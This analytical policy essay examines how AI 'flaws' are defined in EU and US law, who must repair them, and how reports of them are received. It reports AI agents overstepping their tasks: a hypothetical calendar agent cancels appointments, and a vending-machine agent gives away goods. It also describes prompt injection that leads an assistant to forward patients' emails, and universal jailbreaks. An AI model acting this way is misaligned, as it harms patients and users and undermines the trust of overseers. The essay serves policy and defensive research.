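**An exploitable weakness.** The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general security law for products with digital elements, defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". It takes its definition of "cyber threat" from the earlier Cybersecurity Act, and Nolte and colleagues point out that this definition includes unintentional causes. Read literally, an accident could therefore "exploit" a weakness, though hardly anyone uses the word that way. The Cyber Resilience Act's narrower term "exploitable vulnerability" requires an adversary.

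American bills follow the same approach. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill by Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, used the traditional security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Warner's successor bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, keeps them and defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert any of the three without authorisation. Its examples include attacks "designed to circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms" of an AI system, which would cover jailbreaks.

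Another Senate bill, which would protect whistleblowers, uses "AI security vulnerability" in a different sense. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers reporting AI security vulnerabilities*, the term means a lapse that could let someone acquire AI technology, for example by theft. This would cover an unlocked server room but not a jailbreak that produces only harmful text.

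The best argument for defining flaws as exploitable weaknesses is that people can test for them. A researcher can try to make the assistant forward the emails, and the provider can repeat the attempt. Security teams already know how to receive such reports, and they can act before anyone is hurt because a weakness counts as a flaw as soon as someone could exploit it.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. In June 2026, three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which would set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. A proposed replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines a flaw in nearly the same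 way as Longpre and colleagues, but adds that a flaw does not depend on "malicious intent or related harm".

This suits the person who notices the problem. A pharmacist who sees a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose only has to show that the chatbot isn't supposed to do this. She doesn't have to show that an attacker could cause the mistake, or wait until a patient is in hospital.

Under Article 7 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, whether it continues to learn after sale, the needs of its intended users, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety.

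The standard comes from outside the company, and applying it doesn't require finding an attacker or a breached policy. Courts have long applied it to products whose inner workings they don't fully understand. It can be strict where the user is vulnerable. People are also entitled to expect more from an assistant sold to medical practices than from a chatbot sold for writing birthday poems.

**An unacceptable risk.** Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers of the largest models may proceed with a model only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable", though the Code doesn't define a flaw. Providers set measurable tiers for each risk, usually based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests are wrong. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: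 help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

Defining flaws by their risk is attractive because it helps providers prioritise. Every large model misbehaves sometimes, and a provider that treated each bad answer as equally urgent might neglect the few that could contribute to a catastrophe. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a rare failure can matter more than a common one if the harm is severe enough.

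### Five cases

The table applies the four definitions to five invented cases. The "exploitable weakness" column follows the ordinary meaning of exploitation, which requires an adversary, and the last column follows the Code of Practice.

| Case | Exploitable weakness | Policy violation | Product defect | Unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to hot-wire an old car, which many websites also explain | Disputed | Yes, if the policy forbids it | Probably not | No, unless the method also unlocks something worse |
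| A hidden instruction makes the doctors' assistant forward patients' emails to a stranger | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not usually |
| A chatbot completes an obscure web page with a private person's telephone number | Yes, if someone can extract it on purpose | Yes, under most privacy policies | Doubtful | Not usually |
| The doctors' assistant confidently recommends a dangerous dose to a patient with liver disease | No | Yes, if an explicit or implicit policy requires safe advice | Yes | Not usually, unless the error is widespread |
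| An agent, asked to tidy a doctor's calendar, cancels six appointments | No | Yes, if its task was only to rearrange them | Possibly, if patients could miss urgent care | Possibly, as a warning sign |

The car jailbreak shows why the American drafters extended their list. The user has stolen no data and altered no file, and the chatbot is still running, so on a traditional view of security there has been no breach. The Senate's 2026 bill lists attacks on safety mechanisms, but only as examples of ways to subvert confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its drafters presumably regard a disabled safeguard as a loss of integrity. Under product law, the jailbreak is probably not a defect, because instructions that anyone can find online hardly make a chatbot less safe than the public may expect.

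A harmless answer is not enough reason for a provider to dismiss the report, because the person reporting it may have deliberately chosen a mild question to avoid asking for something dangerous. If the same wording also gets the model to help with a nerve agent, the flaw is the jailbreak method, which the question about the car only demonstrated. The provider therefore has to try the jailbreak on more dangerous requests before it can apply the Code's test.

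In the email case, three definitions more or less agree, and a provider would struggle to deny that it had something to repair. The Code's test leads to a different answer because a risk to one practice's correspondence is not systemic, though the risk from a model that let attackers into thousands of hospitals might be.

CEN-CENELEC classify the extraction of training data, such as the telephone number, as a confidentiality attack. Yet the attack works only because the model has memorised the data, which looks like a weakness of the model whether or not anyone attacks it. The provider may therefore have to deal with the same number under two headings of the standard. If a user comes across the number without trying to extract it, there is no attack, but the model has still memorised the number. Product liability law is a poor fit because a published telephone number usually threatens privacy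 rather than physical safety, although it might threaten the safety of someone hiding from a violent former partner. Data protection law applies in all these cases.

Which thresholds a wrong dose meets depends largely on scale. Suppose 2,000 practices each ask the assistant 50 questions about doses a week, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. That makes 100 wrong answers a week. If one in 100 of those is dangerous, one patient a week is at serious risk. That risk would be intolerable in a medical product, but far below the weapons and cyberattack thresholds that dominate a frontier company's safety framework. If the error came from a model behind hundreds of medical products, the model's provider might have to treat it as a systemic risk to public health. Nobody can tell from a single wrong answer which of these situations applies.

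The calendar agent is the least settled case. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real example in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts, but it offered deliveries it couldn't make without anyone tricking it.

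Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's performance measures of accuracy, consistency and robustness suit agents badly. Robustness comes closest to fitting. An accuracy score works for a system that sorts X-rays into two groups, but it is unclear how to score an agent that organised most of a calendar correctly and also cancelled six appointments. The measures may not even apply to most agents, because they are requirements for high-risk systems and being an agent doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. A policy that an agent must stay within its task would cover the cancelled appointments, if someone had written one or a regulator was willing to infer it.

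### Cases missed and cases wrongly caught

One complaint about the security definition is that it misses both the wrong dose and the cancelled appointments. Its defenders can reply that other rules deal with accidents, and that a security team wouldn't know what to do with a medical error. That is a good answer for high-risk systems, which have the robustness duty, but a much weaker one for general-purpose models. A report about a dangerous dose from one of these models might not be covered by any rule until someone was hurt, and then it would be a question of liability.

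The security definition is also too broad. It covers traits that users want, such as a model's readiness to follow instructions or its skill at finding software bugs, because attackers can exploit them. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) explains that such broad wording is tolerable in the Cyber Resilience Act because the law requires manufacturers to run a process for handling vulnerabilities. Nobody could promise a complex product free of them. *Certifying Ghosts* also argues that AI has outpaced the law's design, which dates from a proposal published two months before ChatGPT's release. If AI tools keep finding vulnerabilities faster than people can assess them, the duty to handle each one will require more work than its drafters expected.

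The breadth of the policy definition causes a different problem. The definition includes "other undesirable effects", so if a company tells its chatbot never to recommend a rival's products, a user who gets it to do so has arguably found a flaw. That would be absurd in a law with large fines, but it matters less in a reporting system, where the recipient can grade reports after they arrive. The U.S. House of Representatives amendment would have NIST support ways of measuring severity so that companies know what to repair first. Hearing early about a flaw like the dangerous dose is worth receiving a few trivial reports, though a small company with many reports to review might disagree.

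Courts usually apply product defect law after someone has claimed for an injury, so they see the model's wrong answer but not its many acceptable ones. In hindsight, this could make every serious error look like a defect. The Directive provides some protection, as a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. Courts can also consider more than the single failure. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could be defective because others in its series had an abnormally high risk of failure, without proof that this particular one was faulty. The reasoning suits AI models well, since they also fail at a certain rate.

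The Code's test does not cover most of the harm that ordinary users are likely to suffer. For the largest models, other laws may not protect users either, because they include no general duty to prevent accidents. The Code's supporters can reply that the test was never meant for problems with telephone numbers and calendars, but they cannot safely assume that other laws cover those problems.

The Code can also require a provider to stop a model that has nothing wrong with it. If a model becomes good enough at finding vulnerabilities to cross a risk tier, the provider has to act even if the model has always followed instructions. It would be odd to call this skill a flaw, but stopping is the right response because the risk is the same whether it comes from a broken safeguard or from a skill that no safeguard yet covers.

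### Who sets the standard, and who can lower it

A provider can narrow its duty most easily under the policy definition. If it deletes a promise of safe medical advice and writes that its chatbot is for entertainment, recommending the wrong dose no longer violates an explicit policy, even though the model hasn't changed.

Companies already draw such lines when they decide which reports to accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) collected 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from vendors' disclosure policies. More than 80 per cent of the policies' entries on attacks such as data poisoning and model extraction listed them as eligible, but vendors excluded some other model vulnerabilities relatively often. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. Sending the fourth kind to another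 channel can be sensible, but it would be less so if a legal duty to repair depended on the company's choice of channel.

Longpre and colleagues can reply that their definition includes implicit policies. Few people would accept that a company selling an assistant to doctors had no policy against poisoning patients, whatever its terms of use said. But companies and regulators will infer different implicit policies. The House amendment would have NIST bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to agree on common definitions. That would help, although these groups would find it harder to agree on which medical questions a chatbot should refuse than on what "misuse" means.

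The security definition depends partly on what the provider has authorised, so it is less objective than it looks. If the terms of use let customers test the safeguards however they like, a jailbreak arguably doesn't meet the Senate bill's requirement of being "without authorization". Such terms would help a provider little in the email case, since it can't authorise a stranger to read patients' letters. They might help more in disputes over harmful text, where the provider's rules are often the only ones that apply.

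A provider can also weaken the Code's test, because it sets its own risk tiers. As a model approaches a threshold, the company has a commercial reason to decide that the threshold was too cautious. The Code reduces this risk by requiring signatories to justify their criteria and submit their safety frameworks to the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. How much this helps depends on whether the office has the staff and confidence to reject a justification.

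Companies have the least control over the product defect test. The test takes their instructions and warnings into account, so a clear statement that a chatbot is unsuitable for medical use may affect what people can expect from it. But according to the Directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Small print telling patients not to rely on an assistant would therefore do little to protect a firm that sells it to medical practices. Because companies don't set the standard themselves, they may not learn what the public was entitled to expect until a court decides.

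The sensible definition of "flaw" depends on what happens once a behaviour is called one, so no single definition works for every purpose. The policy definition is the best of the four for collecting reports, because a mistake does little harm when the only consequence is that somebody reads a report. The House bill's broad wording is acceptable because its reporting programme would be voluntary. A duty to repair, backed by fines, needs a minimum standard that the provider can't rewrite. For the doctors' assistant, one dangerous answer would be enough for a report, while the duty to repair could begin at an error rate set by a medical regulator.

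## Deciding who is responsible for the repair

Once a behaviour counts as a flaw, somebody has to find out which part of the product causes it. Two companies made the doctors' assistant, and the AI Act puts them under different rules. The company that trained the model has the duties of a model provider, and the European AI Office supervises its compliance. The company that built the assistant has the duties of a system provider, most of which apply only to high-risk systems. Because the Act assigns duties by role, the company that has to act on a flaw isn't always the one that can repair it.

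### Tracing a flaw to its source

Engineers usually trace a flaw by changing one part of the product at a time. Suppose the assistant drops the word "not" from its summaries of hospital letters in 12 of 400 test runs. The firm can send the same letters straight to the model, without the instructions and tools the firm added. If the model still drops the word about as often, the instructions are probably not the cause. The firm can then put a different model into the otherwise unchanged product. If the errors nearly stop, the original model is probably the source.

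The results are often less clear. A company that sells a model through a programming interface may add its own filters, so the firm using the model can't always test the weights alone. People also change several things at once. Anthropic reran its vending machine trial with better models and better oversight, including a second AI agent as "CEO". Gardhouse and colleagues report that results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially, but this doesn't show how much the new models contributed. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

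In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) more carefully separated the model's contribution from that of the rest of the system. They planted nine vulnerabilities in a program of about 550 lines, along with safe code that looked dangerous. Their full system combined a very small language model (1.2 billion parameters, or adjustable weights) with hand-written search patterns, prepared inputs likely to crash the program, and a tool that detects memory errors as the program runs. It found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes on a laptop. When they switched off the hand-built parts, the model produced no input that crashed the program. It pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine and named the correct type of error for only one.

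The perfect score means little by itself, because Riegler and colleagues had adjusted the pipeline to these same nine bugs over five versions, and an early version scored 100 per cent by reading the answers in the program's comments. The gap between the two runs is more informative. By their own breakdown, the pipeline's ability to find bugs came almost entirely from conventional analysis tools, so banning this model would have removed very little of it. Larger models, which they didn't test, might have found more unaided. But they cite another study in which one unchanged model completed between 20 and 80 per cent of 89 tasks, depending on the software around it.

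Some flaws have no single source. When the assistant forwards letters at a stranger's request, the model followed instructions it should have ignored, and the firm let it send mail without approval. Either company could have prevented the leak. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, describes a harder, hypothetical case in a hospital. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set its alarms on the ward. The first vendor releases an update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms are still tuned to the old scores, so they may become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. It would be odd to call the update a flaw, since it improved the scores.

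### What a model provider owes to downstream firms

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models bind only their providers, as the European Commission explains in its online guidance. An employer that buys model access for its staff doesn't have to check whether the model complies. Article 53 requires the provider to give documentation to firms that build the model into their own systems, so they understand its capabilities and limitations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must offer this documentation on its own initiative and keep it up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical requirements, and the origin of its training data.

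That list does not include newly found flaws. A model's tendency to drop "not" from medical letters is plainly a limitation, so a provider that learns of it ought to revise the documentation. But a firm that has already read the old version might never see the change, and Article 53 does not expressly require the provider to warn customers.

Article 55 also requires providers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2025) treats every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A provider therefore can't avoid responsibility for a known problem by retraining the model a little and selling it under a new name. However, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027, and under the same reading, a newly named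 release from an older run may also get that extra time.

A downstream firm can become the provider of a model it had no part in training. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU market, and the firm builds the model into a product that it sells there, the Commission considers the firm to be the model's provider. The firm would then have to document the model's weights.

### How much retraining makes a firm the provider

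A firm that retrains someone else's model may also become its provider. The Commission's guidelines limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

A common rule of thumb estimates training at six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, that gives:

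6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the doctors' firm fine-tuned this model on 50,000 letters of 2,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all, it would use 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is 1/50,000 of the threshold, so the firm would need 2.5 billion such letters to reach it.

If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead: a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Assuming the 70-billion-parameter model doesn't have systemic risk, its threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²², 63 times lower than before. The firm's fine-tuning would still fall short of that threshold by a factor of about 800.

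This test measures how much computation went into a change, which can be a poor guide to the change's effect. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little computation. CERRE (2025) warned that computation may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk, but a provider can't foresee every small, malicious modification either.

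The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as forward-looking. The test is also only an indicator. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines as leaving the degree of change to be assessed case by case. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could take a different view.

The high threshold mostly helps with repairs, because the firm can train the model to keep its negations without taking on a model provider's duties. Even above the threshold, the firm would only have to document its own modification, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, it would take on the systemic-risk duties too. It is less clear who has modified the model when the firm supplies the letters but the training runs on the original provider's servers. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important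 factor, which would make the original provider more likely to count as the modifier.

### When a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. CERRE gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool for filtering job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't retrained anything.

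Responsibility is less clear when a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff and some people in human resources use it to compare candidates. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The concern is reasonable, though Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, is among the members that supported or advised CERRE's series.

The new provider takes over the duty to correct the system. The original provider must cooperate by supplying information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the help they will give.

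A repair can create new duties. CERRE explains that replacing the model inside a high-risk recruiting system may count as a substantial modification if the system's accuracy changes significantly, unless the original assessment anticipated such an update. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe likely repairs in advance.

Article 25 belongs to the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on it. In March, European Parliament officials provisionally agreed on a position for negotiations with the member states that would extend the article's cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and allow sanctions, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. The final law took effect on 27 July. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026) mentions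 the postponement, a new prohibition and simpler paperwork for smaller companies, but not this extension. The summary may have omitted it, so firms should check the amended article before relying on a provider's help.

### The builder of the surrounding software

Riegler and colleagues argue that the AI Act does not clearly cover the person who builds the software around a model, or "harness". In their experiment, this person's work accounted for nearly all of the pipeline's success. Yet building a harness takes no training computation, so the one-third test can't apply to it. A harness for internal testing may never go on the market, and Article 25's rule on modifications applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Riegler and colleagues propose that whoever controls a system and can foresee its behaviour should have to assess it.

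The argument is strongest for research and testing tools, because the AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and most testing before release. The Act does cover the builder of the doctors' assistant, who is a system provider because it sells the product under its own name. A builder that only uses its system internally can also be a provider, since the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use.

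For commercial products, the main gap is in the duties the Act imposes. The firm is a provider, but its assistant isn't high-risk, so the Act requires little of it beyond telling people they are dealing with AI. A new legal name for the role wouldn't change that. The duty Riegler and colleagues have in mind is also narrow. It would require people who publish or rely on capability figures to measure them properly, but it wouldn't require anyone to repair anything. Riegler and colleagues concede that attackers would ignore it.

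The Cyber Resilience Act offers a better pattern for repairs. Riegler and colleagues point out that a manufacturer must exercise due diligence over the components it uses, including open-source ones, and can't shift responsibility for the finished product entirely onto the component makers. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also tell the component's maker and deal with the vulnerability in its own product. An AI model would probably count as a component, though this is less clear if it runs on its maker's servers. The duty wouldn't cover the missing "not", because that error doesn't involve an attacker.

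### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model. When the provider releases a repaired version 2.1, version 2.0 remains on laptops, company servers and other people's download pages, where the provider can't monitor it. Users can also retrain the new version to remove its refusals.

The AI Act nevertheless has lighter rules for some of these models. Their providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to downstream firms or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. For a model to qualify, its provider must publish the weights and architecture and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A model doesn't qualify if its licence allows only research use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. Models with systemic risk never qualify.

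The Commission justifies the lighter rules by saying that open models contribute to research and growth and that publishing the weights already provides transparency. Openness can also make repairs easier, because a firm with the weights can test the model without the provider's filters and retrain it, while the customer of a closed model has to wait for the provider to repair it.

But a firm can't see from published weights which tests the model failed. The exemption removes the document in which a provider would describe the missing "not", so a small firm might have to discover the problem itself. The provider also can't correct the copies later, which strengthens the case for requiring thorough testing before release, as Riegler and colleagues recommend. They add that a provider's tests show only the minimum a model can do, because others may get more out of it with better tools. Sparing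 small developers some paperwork is sensible, but a short notice of known flaws would take them little work.

After release, a provider can still publish corrected weights, warn users about the old version, remove that version from its own page and offer a filter for firms to add to their systems. Reaching the other copies depends largely on the websites that host models. CERRE notes that the AI Act barely considers these sites, although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to somebody else's site is still its provider.

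EU lawmakers have accepted that a duty to repair must depend on how the system was released, at least for their new prohibition on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. A recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text negotiators agreed in May, covers cases in which users get round the safeguards. The provider must then take adequate corrective measures, as far as these are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital mentions "open-source releases" as an example.

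### One flaw in the doctors' assistant

A hospital letter says a patient should not stop taking a blood thinner, but an AI assistant's summary leaves out the "not". A receptionist notices and tells the firm that makes the assistant. The firm runs tests and traces the error to a closed model that thousands of other products also use.

The firm can act first. That afternoon, it can display the original letter beside every summary and require a doctor's approval, or switch to another model. Only the model's provider can correct the weights, but it may not know about the error. The AI Act doesn't require the firm to tell the provider, because the assistant isn't high-risk. The firm will probably report the error anyway, since it wants a better model, and its contract may require it to.

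Once the provider knows about the error, it should revise its documentation for downstream firms, though it has no express duty to write to each of them. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also consider whether the error is widespread enough to count as a systemic risk.

Other practices may therefore never hear of the problem. Riegler and colleagues borrow the term "accountability horizon" for this difficulty, in which each company knows its direct business partners but little about anyone beyond them. The receptionist may not know which model the assistant uses, and the model's provider may not know that the practice exists. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen these information gaps and that disclosure by providers isn't enough to close them.

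The duties would be stricter if the firm sold the assistant for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm would have to correct the system and inform the practices that use it, and it could rely on its written agreement with the supplier for help. If the model were open-weight and posed no systemic risk, the firm could retrain the weights itself, but the provider might owe it no documentation. Another firm that had downloaded the same weights a year earlier could keep using them without learning of the flaw.

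## Receiving flaw reports and grading their severity

People outside the provider's company notice many of a model's flaws. To use their reports, the provider needs, as a software supplier does, a reporting channel with a clear scope, a safe harbour for researchers, and staff to check the reports and grade their severity. Somebody also has to warn other developers whose models may share the flaw.

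In 2025, Longpre and colleagues judged that AI companies were far behind software firms in handling flaw reports. They proposed three remedies: a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a body to pass reports to everyone affected. Companies and researchers have since adopted parts of each.

### Finding somewhere to send a report

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

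According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google relies instead on reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". It sent no acknowledgement and offered no way to describe how a jailbreak worked. Both are campaigning for better reporting channels, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they aren't neutral. But larger surveys found similar gaps.

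*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. Of these, 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, 40 per cent ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and 8 per cent gave little more than a contact address. Among model providers, only 8 per cent lacked a channel. Only 18 per cent of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws, so having a channel doesn't mean that a company wants to hear about them.

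For the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and asked security researchers to try early versions of the team's own reporting form on real flaws those researchers had already found. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Having to give a name could deter a company's own staff, or anyone who broke the terms of use to find a flaw, from reporting it.

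### What companies accept

The table shows how often company policies accepted or excluded various AI flaws, as counted in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
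| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small because most policies don't mention AI flaws, and the data end in August 2025. Still, it's fairly clear that companies want reports of flaws that expose customers' data or the companies' own intellectual property much more than reports about the model's output.

Eight companies said they excluded flaws because reports didn't demonstrate enough impact, which was the most common reason. Seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five wanted problems they could reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

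Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first reason holds when a user makes a chatbot swear, but not when a user gets instructions for a weapon, because the victims would be people who never used the chatbot. The second is true, but it also applies to prompt injection, and most policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it. Google may simply not want a security team to handle thousands of complaints about offensive text, which is a fair reason to use a separate channel, as long as that channel can take a detailed report.

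The exclusions also leave out many of the problems reported in public. The same study linked 320 reported AI incidents to companies in its sample and found that most public incidents concerned unsafe content, while company policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Longpre and Appel want companies to widen their programmes to include safety and trustworthiness, which would give the pharmacist who sees a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose somewhere to report it.

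A broad scope still needs limits. Anthropic has published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers for its Fable 5 model should and shouldn't block. The classifiers should block help with ransomware and, for now, with penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems with permission. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find is a low-risk use, although the classifiers still block much of it as a safety margin. Getting the model to reveal its system prompt doesn't count as a cybersecurity risk, since Anthropic publishes those prompts. Researchers can use such a list to tell whether a bypass is likely to matter before they write a report.

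### Legal protection and secrecy

Testing a model's safeguards often breaks its terms of use, because the tester has to ask for something forbidden. The terms may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which Longpre and Appel say can deter researchers. They propose that companies promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke the published rules for testing.

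*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 67 per cent of company policies that mentioned AI flaws already made some promise of this kind, compared with 18 per cent of the others. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a promise covering security research may not help somebody who tests for jailbreaks if the same policy excludes jailbreaks.

American state legislators haven't filled this gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, by the advocacy project Disclose.io (2026), reviews ten frontier AI bills in seven states. Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offence for security researchers, but they also lack a safe harbour for people who use a frontier model to test other systems in good faith and with permission.

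Disclose.io worries that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests, even from testers working under contract. It acknowledges that this is an inference, and developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The wording could still make a difference. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" and makes no exception for tests the system's owner agreed to. Connecticut limits "cyberattack" to access without authorisation or beyond what the owner granted, which excludes tests done with permission.

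Connecticut's wording is better, but it doesn't forbid a developer from treating a permitted test as misuse. It also does little for people who test the model's own safeguards, because they often don't have the developer's permission.

Researchers who do find an official channel may have to accept secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their work by criteria they can't see. Under Anthropic's terms, researchers may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies.

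Some secrecy is necessary, since a prompt that gets a model to give weapon instructions is dangerous in itself. A prompt that one company has blocked may also still work on another company's model, which is a reason to keep the exact wording secret for a long time. Permanent silence about the jailbreak's existence is much harder to justify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and letting them inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

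Anthropic already comes close to this for cybersecurity. It set up an open programme for Fable 5 after the US government's action against the model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. But the programme doesn't pay, and it excludes jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons.

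Possessing child sexual abuse material is illegal, so a researcher who saves such an image to prove a flaw in an image model may be committing a crime, even with good intentions. Few of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI study warned people about this. The FLARE-AI form asks about such material at the start and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

### Acknowledging and reproducing a report

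Many companies don't publish a deadline for responding to flaw reports, though doing so takes little effort. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found service commitments, which usually cover response times, in 65 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 31 per cent of the rest.

The law may even discourage companies from replying to flaw reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a company's own record of a risk could help an injured person prove negligence. A company that leaves a report unanswered can more easily claim it didn't know about the flaw. Nobody has shown that any particular report went unanswered for this reason, but legislators could weaken the incentive by requiring companies to acknowledge and keep reports.

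Getting enough detail is also difficult. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name. The receptionist who noticed the missing "not" wouldn't even know that, so the firm that makes the doctors' assistant would have to add the details before passing on her report.

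Longer forms collect more information but discourage people from reporting flaws. The forms in the study ranged from 7 fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53 in MITRE's. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to ask only relevant questions. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine the remaining questions. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

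The standard report that Longpre and Appel describe should also state how often a flaw in a model's outputs appears. If the rate is one in ten, a provider that tries five times has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. Companies that require flaws to be consistently reproducible therefore exclude many real ones. It would be fairer to agree on a number of attempts and the share of them in which the flaw must appear.

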